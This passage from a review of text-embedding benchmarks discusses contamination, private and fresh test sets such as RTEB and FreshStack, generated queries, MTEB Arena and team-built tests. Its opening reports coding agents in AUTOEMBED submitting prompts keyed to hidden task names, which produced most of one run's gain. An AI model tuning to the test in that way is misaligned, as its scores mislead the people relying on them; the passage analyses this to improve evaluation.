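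Developers can also adapt a model to a task without seeing the hidden items. In *AUTOEMBED*, El Assadi, Chung and Shah (2026) had four coding agents train embedding models in 58 runs. The agents worked with half of each evaluation task and were scored on the other half, which was hidden. An audit found no run that had trained on a hidden query with its relevant document. But six submissions used prompts keyed to task names, so the model received different instructions for different tasks. One of the six left the original network unchanged, and its prompts accounted for two thirds of the improvement.

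Such prompts may be legitimate, since a company that only searches contracts can reasonably write a prompt for contracts. But the scores are misleading if readers take them to show how well the model handles tasks nobody has prepared it for.

There is little broader evidence on private tests. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the top five models on each of 60 language model benchmarks could still be told apart. It found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks and concluded that hiding test data does not prevent saturation. Only four of the benchmarks were private, however, so the study could easily have missed a difference. A test can also saturate without contamination, because models improve. The paper's advice to refresh test data and rotate hidden subsets still makes sense, since it limits what developers can learn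 from repeated scores.

Other researchers can't repeat or inspect a private test. *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* (2026) reports RTEB results on 16 open datasets only. Outsiders found many of the faults in public benchmarks, such as CoSQA's mismatched pairs, by reading the data, but only the maintainers can read a private dataset. RTEB's makers warn that one private German legal dataset is biased towards keyword search because it partly relies on BM25 to match queries with documents, but nobody else can check how much this affects the scores.

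### Recent questions: FreshStack

Benchmark makers can avoid secrecy by using text that is newer than the models' training data. Thakur, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *FreshStack*, did this with questions from Stack Overflow:

1. Choose topics that programmers began discussing in 2023 or later. The five are LangChain (a toolkit for language-model applications), recent versions of the web frameworks Laravel and Angular, the game engine Godot 4, and two versions of the image-recognition model YOLO.
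2. Take the questions that have an accepted answer from the site's October 2024 archive.
3. Build a corpus for each topic from code and documentation on GitHub, cut into pieces of up to 2,048 tokens.
4. Have the language model GPT-4o break each question and its answer into essential facts, about three per question.
5. Pool documents found by BM25 and three embedding models. Some searches use the accepted answer as the query, to find documents that the question alone would miss.
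6. Have GPT-4o judge which facts each document supports.
7. Drop every question with a fact that no document supports.

This left 672 questions. They are much longer than typical search queries, averaging 350 to 500 tokens, and often contain code. The relevant documents come from GitHub, so a model can't succeed by having learned which answer belongs to which Stack Overflow question.

The test is hard for existing models. Retrieval from the question alone did far worse than retrieval with access to the answer on all five topics, and reranking did not help on two of them. When GPT-4o first split each LangChain question into smaller ones, the best single model scored 0.270 on a variant of nDCG@10 that rewards covering different facts, and a combination of all four models scored 0.322.

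The labels depend on GPT-4o, and only one human expert checked its output, on one topic. The last step also makes the test easier by removing questions. On average, 11.8% had no document labeled relevant, and a further filter for unsupported facts removed 34.2%. Some of those questions may have had good documents that none of the pooled systems found, so, as with MS MARCO, the test can't measure whether a better model would find them.

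A test like this is safe only for models whose training data ends before the test material appeared. *Test-Time Optimization of Query Embeddings with Ranking Aware Reward Maximization* (2026) applies this principle to SKILLRET, a set of 4,997 queries for finding skills that AI agents can use. The dataset came out after the training cutoffs of all the models in the study, but any later model needs a new check.

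FreshStack is no longer new enough to offer much protection against overlap with training data. Its questions date from October 2024 or earlier, and Thakur and colleagues published the benchmark in April 2025, so the training data for a 2026 model could include all of it. FreshStack is also one of RTEB's open datasets, which gives developers a reason to optimise for it.

Thakur and colleagues designed the procedure so that others can rerun it on newer topics. Stack Overflow updates its archive every quarter. Each edition of the test set can be fully public, so its results are reproducible, but scores from different editions are not comparable. If the best model gets 0.32 on one edition and 0.38 on the next, the new questions may just be easier. Benchmark makers can address this by running some old models on each new edition, if those models are still available.

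### Generated and altered tests

Language models can write new queries for a test set when no new questions are available. AIR-Bench uses them to write queries for real documents and to help check the labels. This method is practical for many subjects and languages. AIR-Bench was useful for comparing the two versions of bge-en-icl because the more heavily trained one did slightly worse on it, while MTEB's scores alone would have shown only an improvement.

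Newly generated queries protect well against copied test pairs, and the makers can replace them whenever they want. They protect less well against imitation, because developers also use language models to write training queries, often from the same kinds of documents. A model can therefore learn the style of generated queries without seeing any from the test. Generated queries may also have the same faults as questions that annotators write from a text, and labels from language models carry the risks of circularity described earlier.

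If the makers publish a fixed edition, anyone can repeat the test, but later models can then train on its text, as with any other public dataset. If they generate new queries for each evaluation, two models may be tested on different queries. Running the generator again does not recreate the old test, especially after a company has changed or withdrawn the language model that wrote it.

Another option is to alter an existing test. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) compares scores on original MTEB datasets with scores on altered versions. In clustering bioRxiv titles, F2LLM-v2-4B fell from 55.98 to 41.28, while three other models lost between 4 and 8 points. Its lead over the next best of the four shrank from 16.5 points to 5.8. Part of the original lead may have come from familiarity with the original data, but the model could also be more sensitive to the changes for other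 reasons. On banking questions, the same model lost the least of the four, falling from 92.30 to 87.55.

### Votes by users: MTEB Arena

MTEB Arena has no fixed test set. A user enters a query, two models each return a result, and the user votes for the better result before learning which models they were. In mid-2026, Hugging Face listed the arena as running and showed 116 likes for it, compared with about 7,670 for the main leaderboard.

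Arenas usually convert votes into ratings on a scale where the chance that users prefer model A to model B is

1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

A lead of 14 points means users prefer the better model 52% of the time. Estimating that preference to within two percentage points takes about 2,400 votes on that pair alone. Combining votes across many pairs helps, but an arena with few visitors can distinguish only models that clearly differ in quality.

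The arena's protection lasts as long as users keep submitting new queries, since developers can't train on them in advance. Developers can still train on the collection the arena searches, and on past votes if these are public. They could also recognise their own model's results and vote for them.

Votes measure something narrower than relevance labels do, because a user sees what the two models returned but not what both missed. In a specialised field, the user may not know which result is correct and may prefer the one that reads better. Nobody can repeat an arena evaluation exactly, because the users and their questions change. At most, an arena can publish its votes so that others can recalculate the ratings.

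### A team's own queries

Someone choosing a model for a single application can test the candidates on that application's data. NVIDIA recommends a labelled test set that reflects real use, with MTEB and BEIR as substitutes for teams that don't have one. In InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces RTEB, a New Benchmark for Evaluating Retrieval Models* (2025), Tom Aarsen of Hugging Face likewise advises people to use their own tests.

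A team could proceed as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of real queries from the search logs, including badly worded ones and ones that led to no click.
2. Run every candidate model on the team's own documents, along with keyword search.
3. Pool the top ten results from each and hide which system found them.
4. Have people who know the subject label every pooled document, with two people labelling some of them to measure agreement.
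5. Compare the models query by query.

If the difference between two models' nDCG@10 has a standard deviation of 0.3 across queries, which is plausible, the average difference has a margin of error of about 0.04 with 200 queries and about 0.02 with 1,000. A small test can therefore rule out a poor model, but it can't show which of two models is better if their scores differ by only 0.01. When models are that close, cost and speed will matter more for many applications than the difference in quality.

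A team's internal documents that were never on the web are very unlikely to be in anyone's training data. This protection can last for years if the team keeps the labels to itself, although a commercial embedding service receives the text of every query and document it processes. The team can also make the test less reliable by repeatedly adjusting prompts and settings to raise the score. Setting aside some queries for a final check prevents this. If the team later adds a model that finds different documents, it has to label those too, or pool bias will lower the new model's score.

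Other people can't repeat a test on confidential data. This matters little when a team is only choosing a model for itself, but a lot when a vendor uses a private test to advertise a model, because readers then have to trust the vendor's choice of queries and its labels as well as the score.
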